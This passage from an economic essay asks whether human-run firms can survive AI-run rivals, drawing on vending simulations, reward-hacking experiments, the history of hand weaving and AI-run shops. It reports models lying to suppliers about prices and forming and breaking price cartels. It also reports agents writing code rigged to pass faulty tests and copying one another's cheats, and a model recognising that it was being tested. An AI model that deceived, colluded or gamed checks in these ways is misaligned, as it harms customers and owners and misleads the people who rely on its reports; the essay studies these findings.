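AI agents can also do several jobs at once. A human-run firm sometimes survives because its better rivals are fully booked, but an AI-run rival can often start more copies of its agents. In simulations with agents that chose at random, Chiu and colleagues found that the agents with the best reputations took a larger share of the work when each could hold more jobs. Work was less concentrated when there were more kinds of job. On a scale from 0 (all agents get equal work) to 1 (one agent gets everything), concentration was 0.70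 with one kind of job and 0.24 with 64. A human-run firm might therefore last longer in a trade with many specialities, if each needs its own skill and reputation.

Simulated vending machines come closer to competition between whole firms. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI models run businesses, created a test called *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model manages one machine for a simulated year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, sets prices and answers complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports September results for models by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each model ran six times alone and played four games against the other two.

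| Model | Final balance alone | Final balance against rivals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three models made less money against rivals, which fits the expectation that AI-run competitors lower *V*, the worth of an AI-run firm before agency loss. But even with three competitors, each model finished with more than 15 times its starting money. These are averages over a few runs, and other differences between the two versions may have contributed to the drop in earnings.

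An earlier round, in July, shows how prices fall. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to the business publication Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle to buy, for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the lower price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the simulation's managers to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

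According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 broke 11 truces over the whole round, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. The temptation to break a truce was strong, because giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin had won one agent all of a rival's water sales. Owners who promise one another to give up AI face the same temptation to break their promise.

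If AI-run firms kept prices high by colluding, human-run firms could stay in business at customers' expense. For example, a person whose costs were $1.90 a bottle, including wages, would earn $0.25 a bottle at a price of $2.15 but lose $0.30 at $1.60. In September's games, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Rejecting collusion is good for customers, but it would make the option of running a firm without AI less valuable.

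### Whether misconduct pays

Much of the misconduct in these games benefited the owner, at least in the short run. Opus 5.5 told one supplier that it was paying another $1.00 for a can of soda when it was actually paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. On 1,000 cans, the lie would save the owner $350. The market would reward such behaviour until somebody found out. The owner could still lose from it later, since some misconduct, such as price-fixing, can lead to heavy fines.

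Hendrycks argued that agents willing to break rules will sometimes do better, so competition makes them more common. The vending results are mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Opus 5.5 also stopped joining cartels, which Opus 5 had done in all six of its games, and earned less than the $11,182 that Opus 5 averaged when playing alone.

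On the other hand, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance in the September comparison, $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. GPT-5.6 Sol won the July games despite paying customers $655 in refunds, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. These models differ in skill as well as honesty, so we can't tell from the comparisons how much lying or refusing refunds adds to profit. A better test would be to run the same model with and without a strict instruction to deal honestly.

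The models also have information about their situation that a real manager would not. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account of a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper that describes how the simulation sets demand. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, suspected that its trading partners were fake, placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. A poor score can therefore reflect suspicion of the test, and a model might lie more freely when it believes that no real person will suffer.

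Success in the simulation doesn't transfer easily to real markets either. AI systems started real businesses for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and all 15 businesses listed by early December 2026 had lost money.

### Whether agents copy one another's cheating

Human-run firms can recover when all AI-run firms suffer the same large agency loss, because prices then rise. Such losses could spread across AI-run firms if agents copied bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents do this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

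The agents had to write programs, but one of the visible tests for each program was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade agents to work around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Honest agents either submitted correct code that failed the faulty test or reported the problem, while cheating agents wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass. An owner who pays for working software and gets code rigged to pass a faulty test has suffered an agency loss, almost exactly the kind of diversion that Pinter models.

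OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put copies of it into teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Other models copied too, to different degrees:

| Model | No accepted cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
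| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A third of the agents in gpt-5.6-luna's teams cheated in the first round, when they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, compared with four of 68 team members who didn't get it and had an empty record. An owner could therefore cause some of her own agency loss just by describing how she checks the work.

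Catching cheats afterwards didn't reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. The rejected code showed them a method that passed the test. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% did when the record showed that the system had accepted it.

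The habit was also easier to break than these figures suggest. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An owner could therefore easily remove much of the effect by regularly restarting her agents, though she would lose some of what they had learned about her business.

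To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

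This is good evidence that losses can spread within a firm whose agents read one another's work. It is weaker evidence that rival firms will end up with the same losses, because rivals don't normally share such records. They might still do so if they share public code or have all bought the same susceptible model. But not all models showed the loss. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

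An owner whose agents cheat could therefore switch suppliers, but she would have to know which one to choose. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the company whose models resist copying may differ from one setting to another.

### Human designers against an AI

None of these markets includes human producers. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,025 people to design or buy simple computer games. Each designer started from a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Tetris, and sent three rounds of requests to an AI coding agent, trying out the game after each. For the games without a human designer, a language model wrote a single paragraph of ideas and passed it to the same coding agent. The language model couldn't try the game or ask for changes, so the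 setup gave the human designers an advantage.

Buyers tried a game and stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. The computer then drew a random price, and they bought the game if the price was below their offer. This gave them no reason to misstate what the game was worth to them. Each designer received the buyer's offer as a bonus.

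In the first study, buyers offered an average of $0.37 for games by human designers and $0.47 for games by the AI alone. A second study recruited 180 people who worked as game developers, graphic designers or content creators. A new group of buyers rated the professionals' games higher on quality than the amateurs' games, but the professionals still lost to the AI. Offers for their games were 0.16 standard deviations lower than for the AI's, or about 5 cents if offers varied as much as in the first study. Buyers also found the AI's games more creative. The AI was ahead at every level of the market except the very bottom, so even the best human games didn't stand out.

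People lost in this experiment even though AI did all their programming, which suggests that human direction added less than an AI's own ideas did, at least for this product. A human-run firm without AI agents would presumably have done much worse, because few of these designers could have programmed a game in a few minutes. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of price competition, because each buyer chose between one new game and its plain version, and producers couldn't undercut each other.

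Some customers might pay extra for human work, which would limit how far competition could erode the option of running a firm without AI. To test this, the researchers labeled each game as human-made or AI-made for some buyers but not for others. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human ones without labels and 6.0 cents more with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that the designer would receive their money made no difference. Buyers had noticed the labels, since they later remembered the designer correctly for 93% of games, and those without labels couldn't tell the two kinds of game apart.

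On average, then, the label was worth too little to make up for the AI's advantage. A human-run studio in this market couldn't have charged more for its games by advertising its human designers, and would have had to charge less than the AI to compete. It would also have had higher costs, because it would have had to pay its designers.

But a floor doesn't require the average customer to care. The reported results imply a margin of error of roughly 6 cents either way on the label's value. If a fifth of buyers would pay 10 cents extra for a human-designed game and the rest were indifferent, the average would rise by only 2 cents, which the experiment would almost certainly not detect. Those buyers might be enough to keep a small studio open.

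The games' one-minute length is a more serious limitation. A buyer who will play for a minute has little reason to care who made the game, or whether anyone will fix it next month. She can't build a relationship with the designer or find out whether the game stays interesting after ten hours. People may care much more about who teaches their children, or whom they can hold responsible when a machine fails. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that a customer who knows a particular producer might develop a preference that a label doesn't create. They expect the result to carry over to ordinary creative jobs, but are less sure about star authors and musicians.

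The designers also overestimated how well they would do against the AI. Before they saw its ideas, amateurs expected their games to fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more. Once they read its ideas, they predicted that the AI would win. An owner who relies on her staff's opinion of their own abilities may therefore overvalue the option of running her firm without AI and tolerate less agency loss than she should, at least until she sees how well her rivals' agents work.

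### Giving an owner the choice

None of these experiments lets an owner dismiss her AI agents and go back to people while her rivals improve. Bankrupt arithmetic agents were replaced only by other AI agents, and nobody in the vending simulation could take a machine back from the model that ran it. The game designers had no AI-run firm to leave. The experiments therefore can't measure how much a human-run fallback is worth or how much loss an owner would accept before returning to it.

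Vending-Bench Arena could be adapted to do this. A person would own one of the machines and keep a share of its profit. At any time, she could replace the AI by running the machine herself or hiring someone at a fixed wage to run it. In half the games, the rival machines would switch to better models midway. The researchers could have the owner's AI divert a growing amount of money, let her see how much it was taking, and record the amount at which she dismissed it.

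If owners tolerated more diversion after their rivals improved, the experiment would support the argument that competition raises the limit. If they tolerated less, it would probably be because better rivals had hurt the AI-run machine more than the fallback. Existing experiments don't show which would happen.

In other games, all the owners could vote to go back to people together, which would show whether they would tolerate less diversion when they didn't have to act alone. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol cost Andon Labs about $104 in fees, so most of the expense would probably be paying people to play. Because the researchers would set the diversion themselves, the experiment would measure only how much of it owners tolerate. To find out whether actual losses rise as well, the researchers would have to let the agents decide how much to take, preferably without the agents realising they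 were being tested.

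## What past industries show about the survival of outcompeted methods

In 1850, about 43,000 people in Britain still wove cotton on hand looms, nearly half a century after power looms had become profitable. Early in the century, hand weavers had earned two or three times as much as a labourer. By 1850, building labourers earned three or four times as much as hand weavers, even though a hand loom could still make as much cloth in a day as before.

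### The decline of hand weaving

Spinning machines had created most of these jobs. From the 1780s, factories spun cotton so cheaply that Britain needed far more people to weave it. Robert Allen (2017) estimates in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that the number of weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Weavers usually worked at home for a manufacturer, who supplied the yarn, collected the cloth and paid by the piece. Between 1793 and 1817, their skill was so scarce that they earned almost twice what they would have if the ratio of their pay to a building labourer's had stayed the same.

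The table shows how the power loom spread. The last column gives the average number of times a minute that the best power looms of around each date passed the shuttle across the cloth, allowing for stops.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | Cloth woven by power | Passes a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% | 35 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% | 65 |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% | 100 |
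| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% | 130 |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% | 200 |

The first power looms were slower than a good hand weaver, who averaged 65 passes a minute throughout the period. They still made money because factories ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women, who earned less than hand weavers. A new machine for preparing the yarn also let one weaver and an assistant run two looms. After that, power looms kept getting faster. The parts firm's fallback of running without AI lost most of its value because its rivals improved every year. Hand weavers faced such rivals for more than fifty years.

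The weavers' pay fell from 240 old pence (one pound) a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, according to a wage series compiled in 1910 and cited in Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). A parliamentary committee calculated that a week's earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat around 1800, but only 103 pounds around 1820. The committee was responding to weavers' petitions, so its witnesses had reason to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

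Most of the fall in weavers' pay came before power looms had much of the market. By 1820, weavers had lost nearly 60% of their 1806 pay, but power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson link the fall to the power loom, and the number of power looms rose about sixfold between 1813 and 1820. But weavers were probably also driving down one another's pay. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, and it had attracted many former spinners. The number of weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820. Allen dates the start of their decline to the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815.

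Something similar could happen with AI. If it displaced people from other trades, and many of them started small parts businesses, those businesses could drive down one another's earnings before AI-run firms had won many customers. Someone who looked only at the market share of AI-run firms would then underestimate how much the fallback of running a firm without AI had worsened.

### Who paid for keeping the old method

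A hand weaver was much like a one-person firm. Lower pay made that firm worth less, but it kept hand weaving affordable for the manufacturer who bought the cloth. A good weaver made about 106 pieces of a standard cotton cloth a year, or just over two a week, so a fall in weekly pay from 240 pence to 99 cut the cost of each piece by about 67 pence. The cloth had sold for about 300 pence a piece in the good years. The manufacturer could therefore cut the price by more than a fifth through lower pay alone, without buying a power loom.

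Low pay let hand weaving survive a large disadvantage in output. Allen's figures imply that a factory weaver running two mid-1820s looms with an assistant made roughly three times as much cloth a day as a hand weaver. The historian David Landes, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, put the advantage at up to fifteen times. Factories also had to pay for buildings, engines and looms, which narrowed the gap in cost, but hand weavers would surely have disappeared sooner if their pay had not fallen.

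By the 1840s, power looms had driven most of Britain's cotton hand weavers out of business, and a power loom built for cotton needed only small changes to weave linen. Ulster's linen manufacturers still used hand looms because a weaver there cost only about a shilling (12 pence) a day. Then the Famine killed or drove abroad so many people that wages rose, and in the 1850s manufacturers began to install power looms. The change was slow, partly because the looms needed further adjustments before they were profitable for every kind of linen.

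In Ulster, hand weaving began to give way when workers became scarce and their pay rose. An owner's interest in keeping a human-run fallback can therefore conflict with her staff's interest in having better jobs to go to. The better the jobs the parts firm's staff could find elsewhere, the more the owner would have to pay them after dismissing her AI agents, and the lower *F*, the worth of her fallback, would be.

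Weavers' high pay may also have made the power loom viable sooner. Allen estimates that the first commercially successful design, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, needed to run at 33 shuttle passes a minute to undercut hand weaving, provided the factory also had the machine for preparing yarn, and it managed 35. If weavers had earned only 70% of a building labourer's wage, as they had around 1770, cloth would have sold for 245 pence a piece instead of 300, and a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete. Designers didn't reach that speed until around 1820, and they got there partly by learning from looms already in use.

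Allen concludes that without the weavers' good years, the power loom might never have been invented. The figures are better evidence that it would have been invented later. Edmund Cartwright, who patented an early power loom in the 1780s, spent about £30,000 on designs that never made money, so some inventors were willing to continue for a long time without a return. Still, high staff costs probably encourage automation with AI too, because developers have most to gain by automating the work that costs firms most. A human-run firm with scarce and expensive staff may therefore face AI-run rivals earlier than one with cheap staff.

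### Why weavers stayed in the trade

Landes thought the weavers kept working by hand out of stubbornness, because they valued their independence more than better factory pay. Acemoglu and Johnson partly accept this explanation but put more weight on the lack of other work. In 1820 Britain had 240,000 hand weavers and only about 11,000 factory jobs in weaving. Machines already did much of the spinning, no other industry nearby was growing fast enough to employ the weavers, and the enclosure of common land had probably made it harder to go back to farming. Once factories began to hire on a large scale in the 1820s, weavers started to leave. Their number fell slowly until the early 1830s and then by more than two thirds between 1835 and 1845.

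A method can remain in wide use long after it has stopped giving its users a decent living. Lancashire had almost as many hand weavers at work in 1832 as in 1820, but they stayed because they had no better work and a hand loom cost little to keep. The survival of human-run firms alongside AI-run ones would similarly be weak evidence that owners had a good fallback. The earnings of those firms would be better evidence.

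The weavers' wages also provide a rough test of whether people's terms get worse when their fallback does. The fallback for someone considering a factory job was hand weaving. In 1806 a factory worker earned 121 pence a week, half as much as a hand weaver, so few weavers would have moved even to a pleasant factory. By 1820 the factory paid 124 pence and hand weaving 99, so a weaver would have accepted the factory's long hours and close supervision as long as they seemed less bad than earning 25 pence a week less.

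Over the same years, factory pay fell by only about 10% after adjusting for prices. The workers' fallback had collapsed and was worth 141 pence a week less. That drop was an upper bound on what employers could take from the people they already employed, and they evidently took far less.

The comparison is imperfect because most cotton factory workers in 1820 were spinners, whose skills differed from a weaver's. It also covers only pay, while the historian E. P. Thompson thought workers' main loss was control over their own time, which they exchanged for long, monotonous days in unhealthy buildings. He blamed this partly on a government that stopped workers from bargaining together. If he was right, factory workers' losses depended on what the law let them do about bad treatment as well as on how badly they needed the job.

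### Competition that strengthens rivals

Hand weavers had almost no way to make their looms faster, but firms can learn. In *The Red Queen among Organizations*, William Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote about AI and wages) argues that competition makes weaker firms either fail or improve. Either way, every remaining firm faces stronger rivals and is under pressure to improve again.

The learning part of this theory assumes that managers look for a better method only when results fall below what they consider acceptable, and stop at the first one that works. If the parts firm cuts its delivery time and takes customers from a rival, the rival's results drop and its managers start looking too. Their improvement then hurts the parts firm. But hard competition also removes weak firms, so those that have survived a lot of it would on average be stronger than those that haven't, even if no firm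 had learned anything.

A simple formula covers both possibilities. Let *E* be how much competition a firm has experienced, and let *R* be the total its rivals have experienced. The firm's rate of failure is its normal rate multiplied by

exp(−*aE* + *bR*),

where *a* measures how much its own experience protects it and *b* how much its rivals' experience threatens it. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.02, and that a firm and its five rivals have all competed for five years. Its own experience would cut its failure rate by 39% if nothing else had changed, but the rivals' 25 years of experience between them cancel this exactly. The firm has improved for five years and is as likely to fail as when it started. A newcomer with no experience would be 65% more likely to fail than the firm.

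With some important exceptions, this account fits the history of the thousands of retail banks that operated in Illinois at some time between 1900 and 1993. Banks that had recently faced competition were less likely to fail, and their rivals were more likely to fail. But competition faced long ago made a bank more likely to fail. A likely reason is what organisation theorists call a competency trap, in which a firm keeps using a method because it has become good at it, even after conditions have changed. Banks also did worse when they had to adapt to many groups of rivals that had entered the market at different times, perhaps because what worked against one group didn't work against another.

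The difference between recent and distant experience matters a great deal for an owner who hands her firm to AI agents. While the agents run the parts firm, nobody practises running it without them against current rivals. After five years, everything her former staff know about competing comes from a market that no longer exists. With the numbers above, a human-run firm that started again from nothing would be 65% more likely to fail than one that had never stopped. If old habits are harmful, as they seem to have been in Illinois, it could be worse off than a complete newcomer. This would lower *F* even if her staff still had all their old skills.

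Barnett also finds that survivors become stronger only in the kind of market where they survived. Their managers tend to miss this because a long record of success makes them overconfident that the firm can succeed at something new. A human-run parts firm that has outlasted many other human-run firms may therefore have learned little that helps against AI-run ones. Because of that record, its owner might overestimate how safe her fallback is.

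Large firms can also lose strength by avoiding competition. In the worldwide market for hard disk drives, large manufacturers led in bringing out new technology, but competition strengthened them less than it strengthened small ones. A large firm can often soften the pressure that would force a smaller one to improve or close. Similarly, a rule that sheltered human-run firms from AI-run rivals would keep them open, but after some years they could be even less able to manage without it.

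These results come from historical records, not experiments, so banks that faced a lot of competition may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. The banks and disk-drive makers also competed against human-run firms that learned at about the same speed as they did. If AI-run firms learn much faster, *R* would grow faster than *E*, and human-run firms would lose ground even while they improved.

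### How slowly markets remove worse firms

Modern data on firms suggest that a less productive way of running a firm can survive for a long time. Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, surveyed 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. A firm at the 75th percentile of productivity got 32% more from the same workers, machines and materials than one at the 25th percentile. Large gaps exist even between firms that make nearly the same product, and they often last for years.

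The survey mainly measured how well firms were managed. Interviewers asked managers open questions about 18 practices, such as how they tracked production and whom they promoted, and scored the answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). To limit bias, they used a double-blind method and based the scores on actual examples of what firms did. Better-managed firms were more productive, more profitable and less likely to go bankrupt in the following year. But only eight firms in the sample went bankrupt that year, although about fifty had average scores of 2 or less, meaning they barely monitored their work and had poor targets and incentives.

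Sales also moved toward well-managed firms, but slowly. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of management scores was associated with sales growth about 1.8 percentage points higher a year. If that difference lasted, the better-managed of two firms that started at the same size would take nearly 40 years to become twice as large as the other.

Badly managed firms were more common where competition was weak. Bloom and Van Reenen compared two groups of firms. The 414 firms in the first group faced few or no competitors, belonged to a family that had passed control to the eldest son, or both. The 308 firms in the second group faced many competitors and were not run by eldest sons in this way. In the first group, 9.7% of firms scored 2 or less for management, compared with 2.9% in the second. Among all firms that faced many competitors, including those run by eldest sons, the share was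 4.2%.

The relative difference was largest in the United States, where 0.6% of the firms that faced strong competition and were not run by an eldest son had such low scores, compared with 5.2% of the others. In Europe, the figures were 5.3% and 11.2%. NBER's *Bossonomics?* reports that India had the lowest average score in a wider comparison of countries, and that many of its firms scored 2 or less.

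An owner can manage her own firm badly, so bad management isn't the same as agency loss. But a firm that doesn't monitor its staff or set sensible targets is likely to have high agency loss too, so the survey gives some support to the idea that market discipline reduces it. The survey can't show whether competition does this by closing the worst firms or by making managers try harder. Bloom and Van Reenen found only weak signs of the first and no clear link between competition and managers' hours. Management could also affect competition, though this would probably make competition's effect look smaller than it is. For example, a country whose firms are well managed imports less, and so appears to have less competition.

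Some firms also miss out on large gains. In a randomised trial, consultants helped some manufacturing firms adopt better management practices. According to PEDL (2017), a research programme on firms in poorer countries, the help cost about $250,000 per firm and raised a typical firm's profits by $325,000 in the first year. The owners could have paid for the advice themselves and been better off within a year, but they hadn't, and their firms had survived competition without it.

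If owners can overlook gains like these, they may easily overlook AI agents wasting a tenth of their firm's value. Slow selection therefore keeps both human-run firms and AI-run firms with high agency loss open for longer. In the parts industry, a firm that lost much more than its rivals closed when its cash ran out, but in the industries that Bloom and Van Reenen studied, its owner might have continued for decades with lower profits.

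### Profit and productivity

Markets favour profitable firms, which are not always the most efficient. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe each producer's output and prices. Most earlier researchers had only sales revenue data, so they treated a firm that charged high prices as if it were efficient.

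Suppose one parts maker spends 7 on each part and sells it for 8, while another spends 9 and sells to loyal customers for 11. The first is more efficient, but the second earns more revenue per unit of cost (1.22 compared with 1.14) and twice the profit per part. Foster and colleagues found that efficiency and strong demand separately affect survival, and that earlier studies had understated both effects by combining them. The second firm could therefore last a long time even though its method is less efficient.

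This is good news for a human-run firm whose customers like it, but ordinary statistics could also understate the threat to one whose customers don't care. Foster and colleagues report in a 2005 version of the paper that young producers charge less than established ones, so measures based on revenue make them look less productive than they are. If new AI-run firms also start by charging low prices, comparing revenue per worker or per dollar spent would understate how efficiently they produce. An owner who relied on that comparison might overestimate how well a human-run firm would do against them.

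When customers can't judge quality, the firm that does worse work may even be more profitable, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market.

### How far the cases apply to AI

The weavers show that a way of working can lose most of its value to the people who depend on it long before it disappears, even if the work stays as good as before. This doesn't depend on what kind of machine the rival uses, so it should carry over to firms run by AI agents.

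The history of the power loom doesn't show how owners behave when a new method serves them badly. A loom might break, but it had no use for the cloth and didn't negotiate with suppliers or decide what to report to its owner. People owned the mills that won, decided what they made and kept the profits. After the old method was lost, mill owners still had the usual trouble controlling managers and overseers, but they had no new agents they couldn't control. The history supports the claim that competition can erode a fallback, but it can't show that owners would then tolerate or suffer larger losses from AI agents.

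Mill owners could also have gone back to hand weaving for a long time. In 1835, when power looms wove 71% of cotton cloth, 188,000 people could still weave by hand, and they worked for very low pay. By 1860 only 10,000 could. Similarly, the owner of an AI-run firm would find it easiest to return to human workers while many people still worked in human-run firms, even struggling ones. The number of skilled people would shrink only after those firms' earnings had fallen, so for some years going back might be unprofitable but still possible. A rule that made all firms go back together would be much easier to carry out during those years than afterward.

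The change might be faster with AI, because power weaving required manufacturers to build factories and equip them with looms and steam engines. In the early nineteenth century, a factory with 100 looms and a steam engine cost about £4,500, or £45 a loom, which was more than two years of a hand weaver's pay in 1820. Power looms took about three decades to go from weaving 5% of cloth to 95%. An AI supplier can start new copies of an agent on computers it already has, though it may need to build data centres to serve a whole industry. Firms would still need time to reorganise, and the survey evidence suggests that many are slow to adopt even methods that pay for themselves within a year.

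Displaced workers might also have fewer jobs to move into. After machines took over spinning, weaving absorbed so many people that workers in the cotton districts stopped attacking the new spinning machines. When weaving was mechanized too, average real wages in Britain barely rose until the 1830s, and most workers shared in the gains only after about 1850, when industry was creating many new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Johnson think this recovery also needed workers who could vote and bargain for a share, and they expect the same to hold for AI. But a power loom could only weave, and if AI agents can also learn the new kinds of work as they appear, displaced people may find that the next trade they enter is already being automated, as many former spinners did when they became weavers.

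A human-run firm could then hire cheaply, as cotton manufacturers did in the 1820s, but it could not cut wages below what its staff needed to eat. Hand weavers' pay fell to roughly that level, and they still lost their customers to power looms.

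## How AI-run and human-run firms compare so far

The best-documented AI-run businesses of 2025 and 2026 have mostly lost money, and none of them has beaten human-run rivals in an open market. Power looms, by contrast, were already profitable when they began to replace hand weavers. Firms whose staff use AI tools are far more common than AI-run firms and have gained more from AI, though less than the amount of code their programmers now write would suggest.

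These firms give the owner of the parts firm an option between handing everything to agents and giving up AI. Suppose her firm is worth 100 when run by people alone, 110 when run by people who use AI tools, and 120, before agency loss, when run by agents. Her best alternative to the agents is then worth 110 rather than 100, so she will tolerate an agency loss of up to 10 rather than 20. That limit would stay at 10 even if AI-run rivals made a firm without any AI worthless, as long as people with AI tools could keep up.

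### An office shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices, while people did the physical work. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and the shop lost money. Anthropic wrote in its first report on the trial, *Project Vend*, that it "would not hire Claudius" because the agent made too many mistakes.

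Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a much better second attempt. Newer models ran the shop, with a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

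Adding an AI chief executive to supervise Claudius helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects the shop may have become profitable despite the chief executive. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. For example, both were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. These shared weaknesses support Mohseni's advice to choose monitors from outside the population they watch.

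The profits are weak evidence of how AI-run firms would do in open markets. Most of the customers were Anthropic's own staff, and a stress ball with the company's name on it was among the favourite products. The agents also needed what Anthropic called "a great deal of human support", which included stacking shelves and getting them out of awkward deals. If nobody charged the shop for that labour, its real margins were lower. Less friendly customers did more damage. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal persuaded the agent running a machine in their newsroom to give away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

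### A boutique and a café

Andon Labs has since opened businesses that serve the public. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent runs each one, and that other agents under it handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave $100,000 and a credit card to an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude.

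Luna, the AI agent running the shop, chose the goods, designed the space and hired two people, but it didn't schedule anyone to work on opening day. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) adds that Andon Labs' founders helped with the lease and permits, and that the company employs and pays the staff. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that the agent first needed a reminder of a policy it had written.

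By mid-September, Luna had $60,000 left of its $100,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model. The balance had fallen by about $8,000 a month. At that rate, the money would run out in less than eight months, long before the lease ends.

How far AI runs this shop is also debatable. According to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted on Slashdot, one clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI kept a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to look for something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. People who quietly ignore bad instructions reduce agency loss, but an owner who looked only at the results would credit the AI agent for their judgment.

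Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done no better. Its AI agent, Mona, arranged the electricity, found wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports an employee's guess that earlier orders no longer fit in the limited text the model could consider at once. In its first four weeks or so, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up.

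Sales then seem to have fallen. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that by November, most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and the AI often cost as much as the café took in or more. Ten purchases at $8 each would bring in $80. One cause was that Mona stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food altogether after some pastries went unsold in the summer. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) describes office workers and families coming in at lunchtime, finding almost nothing to eat and leaving. This is a small example of Christiano's worry about AI that pursues goals that are easy to measure, since Mona could count discarded pastries more easily than the customers who would have bought lunch.

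If the AI alone costs more than a café takes in, the café loses money even before counting agency loss. An owner who wanted only profit would hire a human manager or close the café. Andon Labs has a reason to continue anyway, because it wants to find out where AI agents fail.

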